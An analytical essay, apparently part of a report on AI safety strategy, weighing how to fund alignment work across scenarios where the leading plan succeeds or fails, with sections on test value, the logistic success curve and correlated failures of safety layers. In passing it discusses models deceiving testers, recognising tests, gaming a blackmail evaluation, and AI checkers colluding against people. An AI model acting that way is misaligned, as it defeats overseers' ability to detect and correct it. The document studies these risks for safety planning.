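Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive a general version of this from a model of a company that pays to evaluate an AI agent it has put into service. If the company has no capacity for repairs, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, its expected losses are the same with and without the evaluation, so the evaluation has no benefit to offset its cost. They conclude that nobody can judge the evaluation budget separately from the repair budget. They derive this result from their model and do not test it with their data, which come from an agent that conducts job interviews, but it is hard to see how it could be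 wrong if the evaluation's only purpose is to guide repairs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the practical point that a company may get an accurate result from a test for dangerous capabilities and let other priorities override it.

Suppose the 3 points come from a 60% chance that someone acts on the warning, times a gain of 5 points if they do. A capacity to halt might raise that chance to 90%, which would make the tests worth 4.5 points in an unnoticed failure. The tests and the capacity to halt would then have a combined expected value of 2.10, although their two rows add up to only 1.80. If nobody could act on the warning, the tests would be worth only the 0.25 from the middle world, where developers can respond by retraining the model.

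The extra 0.30 comes from having both the tests and the capacity to halt. If the tests already exist, adding the capacity to halt is worth 1.25, more than research. A funder who compares each project separately with the situation today could therefore reject both, even though they are a good combination.

A greater ability to respond to test results does not always make tests more valuable. Zhang and Esposito point out that a company able to repair everything for free would do so and would learn nothing useful from an evaluation. When repairs are costly, the company can use the findings to decide which ones are worth making. Halting AI development would be extremely costly, so even a government with full power to halt it would want good tests to help it decide when to do so.

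In practice the two rows also overlap. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a halt would need, among other things, measurable capability levels that trigger required responses, so a halting system of that kind already includes a test.

Other kinds of work partly replace each other. If a halt comes early enough, there will be less of an emergency to respond to, so halting and emergency response together might gain less than 6 points in a noticed failure. This matters for the advice in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* to combine measures that depend on different conditions. Research and a capacity to halt fit that advice. Tests and a capacity to halt depend more on each other, because in an unnoticed failure the warning and the response must both work. That combination may well be worth building, but it doesn't give the same protection if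 one measure fails.

### Diminishing returns and crowding

The table gives each kind of work a single value, but the tenth team working on a problem usually adds less than the first. Suppose each additional unit of the same work is worth half as much as the one before. A funder with four units to spend should then buy one unit of each kind, because even emergency response, at 0.525, is worth more than a second unit of research, at 0.50. The small differences at the top of the table would hardly affect the decision.

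Gan, an economist, gives a more detailed illustration. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during a dangerous 18-month transition. At full speed, the model has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company can lower this by moving computing power from customers to safety. With the best timing Gan found, the results were:

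| Customer services given up | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction for each further 1% given up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 51% | 2.1 points |
| 34.5% | 36% | 0.65 points |
| 69.1% | 30% | 0.17 points |

Part of this decline comes from Gan's assumption that safety learning rises with only part of the increase in computing power. The 75% figure is a judgement that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table therefore illustrates how quickly returns could fall and should not be read as an estimate.

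At the largest sacrifice in Gan's model, a company has better options than taking everything from customers. If it could also slow its capability research, it would reduce the risk to between 14% and 21%, depending on how much customers could use of the computing power freed at the end of the transition. When returns to one measure have fallen this far, a different measure often reduces risk more for the same sacrifice.

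*Saturating the Difficulty Levels of Alignment* proposes dealing with diminishing returns by spreading researchers over the possible difficulty levels of alignment in proportion to their probability. This is a reasonable starting point, but it follows from the formula only under fairly special conditions. Success must be equally valuable at every level, and each doubling of effort at a level must add the same amount of value there. The rule gives the wrong answer if one level needs a hundred researchers before anything works, or needs none at all.

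Other people's work matters for the same reason. The entries should measure what the next unit of work adds to what will happen anyway, and companies have commercial reasons to fund much of the leading research themselves. Forethought applies this reasoning to when AI fully automates AI research. If that happens by the end of 2027, few governments will have had time to prepare, so the work is more neglected. If it happens in 2035 or 2045, many more people will probably be working on the problem, so an extra person will make less difference.

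Who is doing the work also matters. Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on the early date, when skilled people would be scarcer than money. Funders may do more good in the later scenarios, because new projects need time to absorb large sums. Forethought describes the note as rough, and the field has changed quickly since. Its judgements still show that one table can't serve everybody, because some people can add the same amount of value more easily than others.

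### Timing

Some work is worthless if it arrives late, and some takes years to have an effect. Forethought's examples of slow work include outreach to school pupils and support for politicians in junior offices. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are worth most if there is little time. Work that assumes little time can keep some value if that assumption turns out to be wrong, because it trains people who can move on to other problems.

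In Gan's model, early safety research does more good because each piece of knowledge reduces all later danger. Devoting a large share of the company's computing power to safety research at the start and less later lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%, compared with 58% for a constant share at the same cost to customers. The best schedule starts with a share of more than a third.

In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety later on could be right only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the transition. A supporter of the leading plan could argue for waiting because safety research will be much more productive once AI does it. There is some reason to hope for a large enough gain, since Claude agents worked quickly through known alignment failures in Anthropic's experiments. But the plan's success depends partly on that gain, so anyone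 preparing for the plan to fail shouldn't rely on it.

Test results also go out of date. In Zhang and Esposito's data, the interviewing agent changed between recorded updates. After about five weeks, an old evaluation was too uncertain to detect a change as large as the biggest update. They call the five-week figure imprecise, and a frontier model might change faster or slower. Either way, the value of independent tests depends on someone paying to repeat them.

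### Harm in the worlds where the plan works

Work meant for a world where the leading alignment plan fails can do harm if the plan succeeds. In the example, halting does half a point of harm in the easy world. Doubling that harm lowers halting's expected value to 0.775, below that of independent tests. Because the easy world is the most likely of the four, even a small harm there can outweigh a large benefit in another.

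In Gan's model, slowing AI down makes people wait longer for better services and exposes them for longer to the dangers of existing AI systems. In return, safety research gets more time before stronger systems arrive. At the smallest sacrifice in the table above, cutting capability research is worthwhile if customers cannot use the computing power it would free at the end of the transition, and hardly worthwhile if they can use it all at once. The alignment problem is equally hard in both cases, so the difference comes from whether customers can use the freed computing power, an economic fact that the four worlds leave out.

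Counting every good outcome as equal creates a similar problem. Convergence Analysis notes that the strategy that most reduces catastrophic risk from AI may not be the one that most reduces catastrophic risk overall, because AI could help reduce other risks. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because the faster transition carries a greater risk that a few people seize power. At 50%, cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the later scenario would be worth as much as cutting it by 1.5 points in the earlier one. These estimates depend heavily on political guesses, but leaving them out means assuming that the two futures are equally valuable.

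The leading research can also do harm. Anthropic found that training on near-copies of a test can make a model look aligned without improving it much. If extra research of this kind made people more confident in a bad model, and so were worth −1 instead of 0 in an unnoticed failure, the research row would drop from 1.00 to 0.80 and from first place to third. It seems odd to assume that a mistaken programme is merely useless when it fails, so the zeros in that row may be the most optimistic values in the example.

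### What it is worth to know which world is actual

Suppose a funder can afford only one row of the table and could find out which world is actual before choosing. They would pick research in the middle world, halting in a noticed failure and tests in an unnoticed one. In the easy world they would do nothing harmful. The expected value of choosing this way is

0.25 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.60,

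compared with 1.00 for the best choice made in ignorance. The knowledge is worth the difference, 1.60 points, which is more than any of the four kinds of work.

Partial knowledge is often enough. Learning whether the plan will work, but not which kind of failure to expect, is worth 1.00. Learning only whether we are in the easy world is worth 0.125, because it does little except prevent a needless investment in halting.

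Real evidence is weaker. An early experiment might be only as reliable as the hypothetical audit described earlier, giving an all-clear 95% of the time if the plan will work and 80% of the time if it will fail. After an all-clear, the probability of failure drops from 40% to 36%, and the funder still chooses research. After a warning, it rises to 73%, well above the break-even point of 41%, and the funder switches to halting. Warnings come only 11% of the time, so the experiment is worth about 0.15 points. It is worth nothing to the optimist who starts at 10%, because even a warning would raise the probability of failure only to about 31%, and the optimist would still fund research.

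The most valuable research into how hard alignment is may not be the research that reduces uncertainty the most. For example, Gan's model compares a fixed division of computing power, chosen before anyone knows how safety research works, with the best choice given that knowledge. At the smallest of the three sacrifices, the fixed choice is never more than 0.15 points worse in the ten cases where safety research does not also speed up capabilities. When it does speed them up, the fixed choice can be as much as 5.9 points worse if customers can use all the freed computing power at once. Finding out whether safety research speeds up capabilities would remove the 5.9-point loss, while finding out whether it is unproductive would not reduce that loss.

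This is because low productivity makes all the affordable options worse but doesn't change their ranking much, whereas the side effect changes which options the company can afford. Gan's exercise treats the knowledge as free and perfect, but a funder would have to pay for it and get it before committing the money. The independent tests in the example are one way to buy it, so adding the full 1.60 points to their value would count part of the benefit twice.

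## Should effort go to worlds where the plan fails or worlds where it almost works?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a well-known case for working on the worlds where the plan fails. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If this trial and error can align AI, he argues, people will probably survive, because someone will see the problems and deal with them. The worlds where AI kills everyone are mostly worlds where trial and error breaks down, so he concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the risk should mostly work on those.

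Trial and error could break down because AI improves so suddenly that nobody gets a second try, or because a model deceives its testers. Wentworth thinks more ordinary failures are at least as likely. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard, and the programmers soon learn to make the software fail silently. He thinks training from human feedback works in much the same way, fixing some problems and hiding the rest.

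Testers may also not know what to look for. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works perfectly, but never asks whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol passed its early tests because the harm only showed after decades of large-scale use.

On this view, the easy world needs no help, and nearly all effort should go to the two kinds of failure. The view leaves out the middle world, where the plan works only if people do extra research. Commenters on Wentworth's post mostly debate whether the middle world is likely enough to matter.

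### Two clusters or a spectrum

One critic called the argument "structurally invalid" because it assumes that trial and error either works or fails. If it can instead work to any degree, and people survive if it works well enough, then training from human feedback could still be what saves them, even though it hides some problems while fixing others.

Wentworth replied that trial and error happens without alignment researchers. Customers complain, engineers log bugs, and companies collect examples of bad behaviour and train it away. Companies have commercial reasons to do this, he argued, so a researcher who joins in adds nothing, even in worlds where trial and error succeeds. The critic answered that in some worlds it succeeds only because researchers had already explored methods such as debate between AIs, or had found failures early enough to develop better techniques.

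Wentworth then agreed that he was making a substantive claim about probabilities. He thinks that trial and error will almost certainly fail to align AGI, and that if he is wrong, ordinary commercial engineering will almost certainly be enough. So in his view, "we are unlikely to hit/miss by a little bit".

The critic pointed out that someone who gives up the first claim has little reason to act on the second. Near misses are the worlds where a little more of the same work changes the outcome, so they could be the best target even if they made up 5% of worlds rather than 50%. Wentworth doubted this too. He thinks doing slightly more of what everyone already does is almost never the best option, because the remaining problems tend to be ones the usual approach handles badly.

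How likely the middle world is depends on how much extra research is on offer. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a simple model in which a problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold. If people don't know even the order of magnitude of the threshold, a rough but reasonable assumption is that each doubling of effort is equally likely to reach it. For a threshold somewhere between x and y, the chance of success with total effort z is then

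ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment needs between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that companies will supply 10,000 of them anyway, which gives them a 33% chance of success. Adding 10% to their effort raises that chance by only 1.4 percentage points, but doubling their effort raises it by 10. Wentworth's "tiny slice" fairly describes the gain from the 10% increase but not the gain from doubling, although the beliefs about difficulty are the same in both cases.

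The model treats all effort as interchangeable, which favours Wentworth's argument. If safety researchers do work that companies have no commercial reason to do, they may make more difference than you would expect from their numbers.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleadingly good score on the blackmail test is the kind of hidden problem that worried Wentworth, but Anthropic's researchers caught it with other tests. Customer complaints about bad answers would probably not have revealed it.

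Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks much of the probability lies between the easiest and hardest cases. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic. It runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a notoriously hard question in theoretical computer science. Alignment is at about the steam-engine level if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect. Hubinger expects them to manage that, but thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible.

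His reason is that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems. People could still read what a model had done and judge it, and models with bad aims were poor at hiding them. In 2024 he thought the greatest risk came from extensive training on long real-world tasks, to which he assigned a 20–25% chance of catastrophe. By late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training. Jan Leike agrees, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that alignment is still "on easy mode". We would therefore expect success with current models even in worlds where alignment is much harder than in the easy one.

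*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says there is little scientific consensus on how difficult alignment is. Wentworth's two clusters and the critic's spectrum are both still judgements.

### Why a small push does most near even odds

Suppose alignment has some particular level of difficulty, and that at this level people have a chance p of a good outcome. The odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, x, are the natural logarithm of the odds. Going the other way,

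p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The chance of success plotted against x is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steepest where the chance is 50%. People in AI safety call it the logistic success curve.

Now suppose a project adds 0.1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.105:

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 5.50% | 0.50 |
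| 20% | 21.65% | 1.65 |
| 50% | 52.50% | 2.50 |
| 80% | 81.55% | 1.55 |
| 95% | 95.45% | 0.45 |

For small pushes, the gain is roughly the push times p(1 − p), where p is the plan's chance of success. The same push therefore does about five times as much good when p is 50% as when it is 5%. This is the main mathematical reason to favour worlds where the plan almost works.

But an overall estimate of 50% does not mean that we are on the steep part of the curve. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of a campaign to pass a bill in a city council. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying might well change the result. If they will all follow the mayor, who has already decided, lobbying them will probably achieve little. Someone who doesn't know the mayor's decision would still put the bill's chance of passing at 50%.

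In Forethought's model, uncertainty of this kind reduces the expected gain:

expected gain ≈ push × [m(1 − m) − Var(p)],

where m is the average chance of success and Var(p) is the variance, a measure of how widely the possible chances are spread. If the chance is certainly 50%, a push of 0.1 gains 2.5 points. If it is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the average is still 50% but the same push gains only about 0.5 points. Wentworth and his critic could therefore agree on the overall chance of survival and still disagree by a factor of five about the value of the same research.

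Forethought applied the model to whether a surviving civilisation reaches a mostly great future. With its best-guess distribution, the uncertainty reduced the value of a push by about 60%. Forethought expects a smaller reduction for survival itself, since nuclear near misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed, and it is also easy to think of ways people survive.

The easy end of the curve may be less safe than Wentworth assumes. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* points out that a steam-powered vehicle built in 1769 had no brakes, because earlier steam engines hadn't needed them. Later inventors could learn from that mistake, but a developer whose methods fail on the first superintelligence might not get another try. A company that knows how to align its system could also skip the work because it fears a competitor. Even if alignment is easy and the methods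 carry over to superintelligence, the post's guess is a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment.

Commenters on that post objected that Olah's scale probably counts such dangers as part of the difficulty. The disagreement is partly about definitions. But if people have a 90% chance of success in some world, a push of 0.1 adds about 0.9 percentage points there, nearly twice as much as in a 5% world. And some of the work needed in the 90% world, such as stopping companies from rushing, won't get done through trial and error alone.

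### When the curve does not favour the middle

The value of a push depends on how likely a world is as well as its place on the curve. An equal push is worth more in worlds with a 5% chance of success than in worlds with a 50% chance if the 5% worlds are more than about five times as likely. For 1% worlds, the threshold is about 24 times. Someone as pessimistic as Wentworth could accept the curve and still work on the hard worlds, because they assign those worlds almost all of the probability.

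Or the push may be larger in the hard worlds, perhaps because few people have worked on them. In a world where the chance of success is 5%, it takes a push of about 0.43 in log-odds to gain the 2.5 percentage points that a push of 0.1 gains at even odds. Work aimed at such worlds therefore has to be a little over four times as productive in log-odds to raise the chance of success by the same amount. This seems possible for a neglected problem, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

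The curve is also of little use if effort doesn't move the log-odds steadily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* that nearly all of the difficulty is in getting the risk below near-certain doom, and that "only slightly more effort" would then probably bring it under 5%. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 95% means adding about 7.5 to the log-odds, or 75 of the pushes in the table. If a little extra effort can do that, success has something close to a threshold, and research that seems to achieve nothing may be bringing people nearer to it.

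The curve describes the chance of a good outcome, not the chance that the leading plan works. A world where the plan is certain to fail can still have a 50% chance of a good outcome if people might halt AI development in time, and improving their ability to halt it could then help a great deal. Advice to focus on worlds where the plan fails can therefore be the same as advice to focus on worlds where the odds are close.

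MIRI, one of the organisations most pessimistic about alignment, said in 2024 that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research, which fits this reasoning.

The dispute over how well trial and error works also matters at the pessimistic end. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply to Wentworth, considers whether an extremely careful team could gradually make an AI "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Its author agrees that this would probably fail, but doubts that anyone can know it will. He puts the chance of disaster at 25% from jumps in capability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the team wants. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

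0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

At 11%, a push of 0.1 gains about 1 percentage point, ten times as much as at 1%. The author describes the figures as thinking out loud. The example also assumes an unusually cautious team led by a person of excellent character, so 11% is not a forecast for a real company.

Wentworth replied that training can select for output that looks corrigible without selecting for the thinking that ought to produce it. He also thinks people who test something observable to learn about something unobservable usually misunderstand how the two are related. This seems too strong as a general rule, since the tests that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5 were indirect too, but it is a serious objection to relying on any single test.

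### Hope, and the worlds it selects

People who think they are at the bottom of the curve have trouble staying motivated. Yudkowsky wrote about this in a mostly serious April Fools' Day post in 2022, which proposed "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's strategy. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that doubling it would still leave it at about 0%. He proposed that people aim instead for "dignity", measured in log-odds, with one unit for each doubling of the odds of survival. By this measure, raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% adds as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%.

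Measuring dignity in log-odds ranks projects correctly within a single world, because higher log-odds always mean a higher chance of survival. Averaging the gains over several worlds can give the wrong ranking. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. One project doubles the odds in the 1% world only, and another multiplies them by 1.4 in the 50% world only. The first adds about twice as much dignity on average, but it raises the overall chance of survival by only 0.5 percentage points, while the second raises it by about 4.

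Yudkowsky also warned against assuming a scheme will work on the grounds that everyone is doomed if it fails. He thinks people who reason this way do it again with each unpleasant fact, and soon they are planning for a world that is very unlikely to exist. If a scheme needs three independent lucky breaks, each with a 20% chance, all three happen only 0.8% of the time, and the scheme may use up resources or do damage in the other 99.2%. In his view, the worlds that survive are mostly ones where people kept working on the problem as it really looked and were ready when something unexpectedly went well.

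Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recommends much the same strategy in a more hopeful spirit. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is losing badly can work out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and play as if they will draw one. Ladish wants people to find a real out first, which may take most of their time, rather than bet on a particular unlikely scheme. He thinks it is legitimate to work on one thing that has to go right for people to survive, even if the other necessary things are unlikely.

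The main objection in the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* is that a card player can list the outs, but people facing AI can't. A plan that looks like the only hope may ruin other outs its supporters never thought of. One of these may be that the situation is less bad than it looks, and a desperate gamble would throw that chance away. Another commenter imagined a hundred people playing to different outs and getting in each other's way. Ladish replied that he knew of no outs himself and was working on things an out might require. He also thought too few people were trying to come up with good plans.

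I find the objection stronger against gambles than against preparation. Someone who does not know what the outs are can still do work that many outs would require, such as building tests that people can trust.

Holden Karnofsky took a more optimistic view, which he called "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the AI safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought roughly human-level AI might be easy to align, and that simple measures, such as having some models look for faults in others, might work well. Aligned systems could then outnumber misaligned ones and help with the harder problems that follow. He admitted that each of these possibilities could fail.

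For Karnofsky, this was a reason to work harder. If luck could be enough, people are on the steep part of the curve, where many ordinary improvements in research, standards and security each help a little. Part of his optimism came from the models of the time, which developers trained mostly to predict text and only a little on the results of long tasks. He expected training on long tasks to increase, which he thought would make things worse, and Hubinger saw the greatest risk in such training. Even so, someone who can't rule out a good outcome by luck shouldn't plan as though only a miracle would help.

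### Two conditions that are easy to mistake for forecasts

Asking what would help if the plan fails conditions on failure, while looking for outs conditions on survival. Both are useful ways to generate ideas about different worlds, but neither shows how likely those worlds are.

Take 100 equally likely futures, again with invented numbers. The leading plan works in 60 of them, and people survive in 54 of those. It fails in the other 40, and people survive in 8:

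| | Survive | Do not survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan works | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Plan fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Someone who spends all day thinking about failure may start to treat the 20% chance of survival if the plan fails as the overall chance, which is 62%. Suppose a drastic measure would raise the chance of survival by 10 points if the plan fails and lower it by 10 points if the plan works. The plan fails in 40 of every 100 futures, so the measure would save 4 futures and lose 6, but it would look excellent to someone who takes failure for granted.

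Conditioning on survival misleads in the other direction. The plan worked in 54 of the 62 futures where people survive, or 87%, so a person who studies only those futures may conclude that it is 87% likely to work. Suppose a capacity to halt AI development raises the chance of survival by 15 percentage points if the plan fails and lowers it by 5 if the plan works. With the correct probabilities, it saves 6 futures and loses 3. With the mistaken ones, it seems to save about 2 and lose more than 4, so the person rejects a measure that would have helped.

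In most futures where humanity survives, it would have survived without any extra work, so these futures are a poor guide to what to do next. When choosing a project, the futures that matter are those where it changes the outcome, and these may be rare both among the futures that end in failure and among those where humanity survives.

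## When one safety technique fails, which others fail with it?

AI companies use several safety techniques at once. If training leaves a model with a bad aim, an audit may catch it, and if the audit misses it, a monitor may notice the bad behaviour later. Engineers call this defence in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in depth* calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense" at nuclear facilities, so that safety never depends on a single layer.

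The psychologist James Reason pictured layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind cites it as a way to guard against misuse.

Two safety techniques are redundant if either could do the job alone, and independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Techniques can easily be redundant without being independent, and then they fail together more often than people expect. A technique that fails for the same reason as the leading plan is worth very little when that plan fails, which is when people most need it.

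### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose there is a shared failure condition, a circumstance that defeats all three layers at once, with a probability of 5%. Perhaps models have learned to recognise tests. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so when the condition is absent, each fails with a probability q such that

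0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10,

which makes q about 5.3%. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95q³ ≈ 5.01%.

Joint failure is now fifty times as likely, although each layer's failure rate is unchanged. Someone who measured only those rates could not tell the two cases apart.

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, gives the same formula for two layers in a study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. He points out that even a fairly small shared cause can dominate the result. It also changes which improvements are worth making:

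| Change to the three layers | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|
| None | 5.01% |
| Add a fourth layer with the same weakness, failing 10% of the time overall | 5.00% |
| Add a fourth layer that fails only under the shared condition | 5.00% |
| Add an independent layer that fails 99% of the time | 4.96% |
| Add an independent layer that fails 50% of the time | 2.51% |
| Halve the probability of the shared condition | 2.51% |

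An independent layer that almost never works helps more here than a layer that is perfect except for the shared weakness. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar point about people and AI looking for hazards together. If a person finds 80% of the hazards and an AI finds 70%, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 6%. If the AI finds only hazards that the person also finds, they still miss 20%.

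It is hard to judge whether safety layers are independent by looking only at the layers themselves. At the collider, some instruments detect a developing fault from electrical readings, some from the position of the beam and some from escaping particles, but they may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. Similarly, an AI company could have several excellent audits that all depend on one executive's willingness to delay a release.

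Layers can also share a mistaken estimate. In 2008 an electrical fault at the collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. Safeguards sized for the same worst case may all be too weak if that estimate is too low.

### How similar are the mistakes of different AI systems?

The leading plan uses AI to check AI, so it matters whether a second model would catch what the first one missed. Researchers have measured this for ordinary mistakes.

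*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and made many of the same errors. In the new version, AI agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared bugs came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

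Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But the gain was very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed, so the rest failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once.

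A panel of AI judges did worse. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. To find how many independent votes a panel of k judges was worth, Kohli used the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

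All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected to happen less than once if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, and the panel as a whole was barely more accurate than its best member. "Wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that the models have in common.

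*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. If this continues, AI review will become a weaker safeguard as people come to depend on it more.

These experiments are good evidence that using models from different companies does not make errors independent. But none of them involved a model trying to deceive anyone, so they do not measure how often two models would both miss sabotage.

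### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques. They chose seven, including training from human feedback, training from AI feedback, and debate between two AIs. The other four are:

- *Weak-to-strong training*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one will end up better than its supervisor.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
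- *Scientist AI*: a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats.

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- *Cost*: developers cannot or will not pay the safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance that comes with building an AI safely.
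- *Capability*: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- *Early deception*: models start pretending to be aligned early in their training.
- *Collusion*: AIs that should check each other cooperate against people instead.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- *Hard checking*: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
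- *Bad generalisation*: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Their table gives the following verdicts:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
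| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

"Fails" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the entries are their judgements, based on arguments and published research. Nobody has measured how often these techniques fail together.

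Dung and Mai sort the techniques into three groups. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into how companies already build models, but all three fail under five of the seven conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification hold up under most of those conditions but are expensive. Debate and representation engineering are moderately expensive, and each holds up under conditions where the other fails.

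The techniques in the cheap group are mostly the training methods the leading plan depends on. Adding one of them to another is much like adding the fourth layer with the same weakness in the worked example.

### Where the table and the text disagree

The paper's text contradicts its table in several places, and some of the differences affect its conclusions.

For iterated amplification, the table has "holds" under early deception and collusion. According to the text, AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, the table leaves capability unclear, but the text describes it as a failure condition because a system without goals could still manipulate people or acquire goals as it became more capable.

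Both the table and the detailed analysis list bad generalisation as a way representation engineering could fail, since it might train a model to deceive more skilfully. But the closing discussion gives early deception as its only weakness.

That discussion also says Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure conditions. The table lists two for iterated amplification, the same number as for representation engineering. But the text describes four for iterated amplification, which makes it a weaker candidate than the paper suggests.

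For someone who already uses the cheap techniques, the number of weaknesses matters less than which ones they are. Of the five conditions that defeat the whole cheap group, each of the other techniques holds up under this many:

| Added technique | According to the table | According to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | 3 | 3 |
| Iterated amplification | 4 | 3 |
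| Scientist AI | 4, with 1 unclear | 4 |

Debate covers only one condition, early deception, but this is valuable because so few other techniques cover it. The case for debate rests on proofs that honest debaters win under idealised assumptions. However, two deceptive models might have good reason to collude, and according to the table, debate fails under collusion. Its protection against early deception may therefore disappear if the models can cooperate.

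### How much the shared entries prove

The capability column makes the techniques look more alike than they are, because two techniques can both be marked "fails" for different reasons. Human feedback breaks down when people can no longer judge a model's answers. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have trouble if one generation of models is so far ahead of the last that the old model cannot supervise the new one. If AI became superhuman in small steps, human feedback might fail while the other two kept working.

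Later experiments also suggest that the verdict on bad generalisation, which covers six of the seven techniques, applies less uniformly than it first seemed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on ethical advice carried over well to unfamiliar tests, while training on near-copies of a test did not. Both methods train on examples, so the choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of technique.

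The table may understate the overlap in other ways. It covers one condition at a time, but several could occur together. For example, if developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI and models also learn to deceive early, representation engineering will not work as a substitute. People who work at the same company and share the same beliefs about AI might also make the same mistake in applying all seven techniques.

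Dung and Mai deliberately left out safety evaluations, monitoring and governance, which they consider promising additional layers because they work so differently from the techniques in the table. The table is therefore more useful for choosing between training methods than for estimating the total risk.

### The case for funding techniques that fail differently

Dung and Mai conclude that funders should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The worked example supports this as long as a shared condition causes most joint failures. If the techniques failed independently, the more reliable one would be better.

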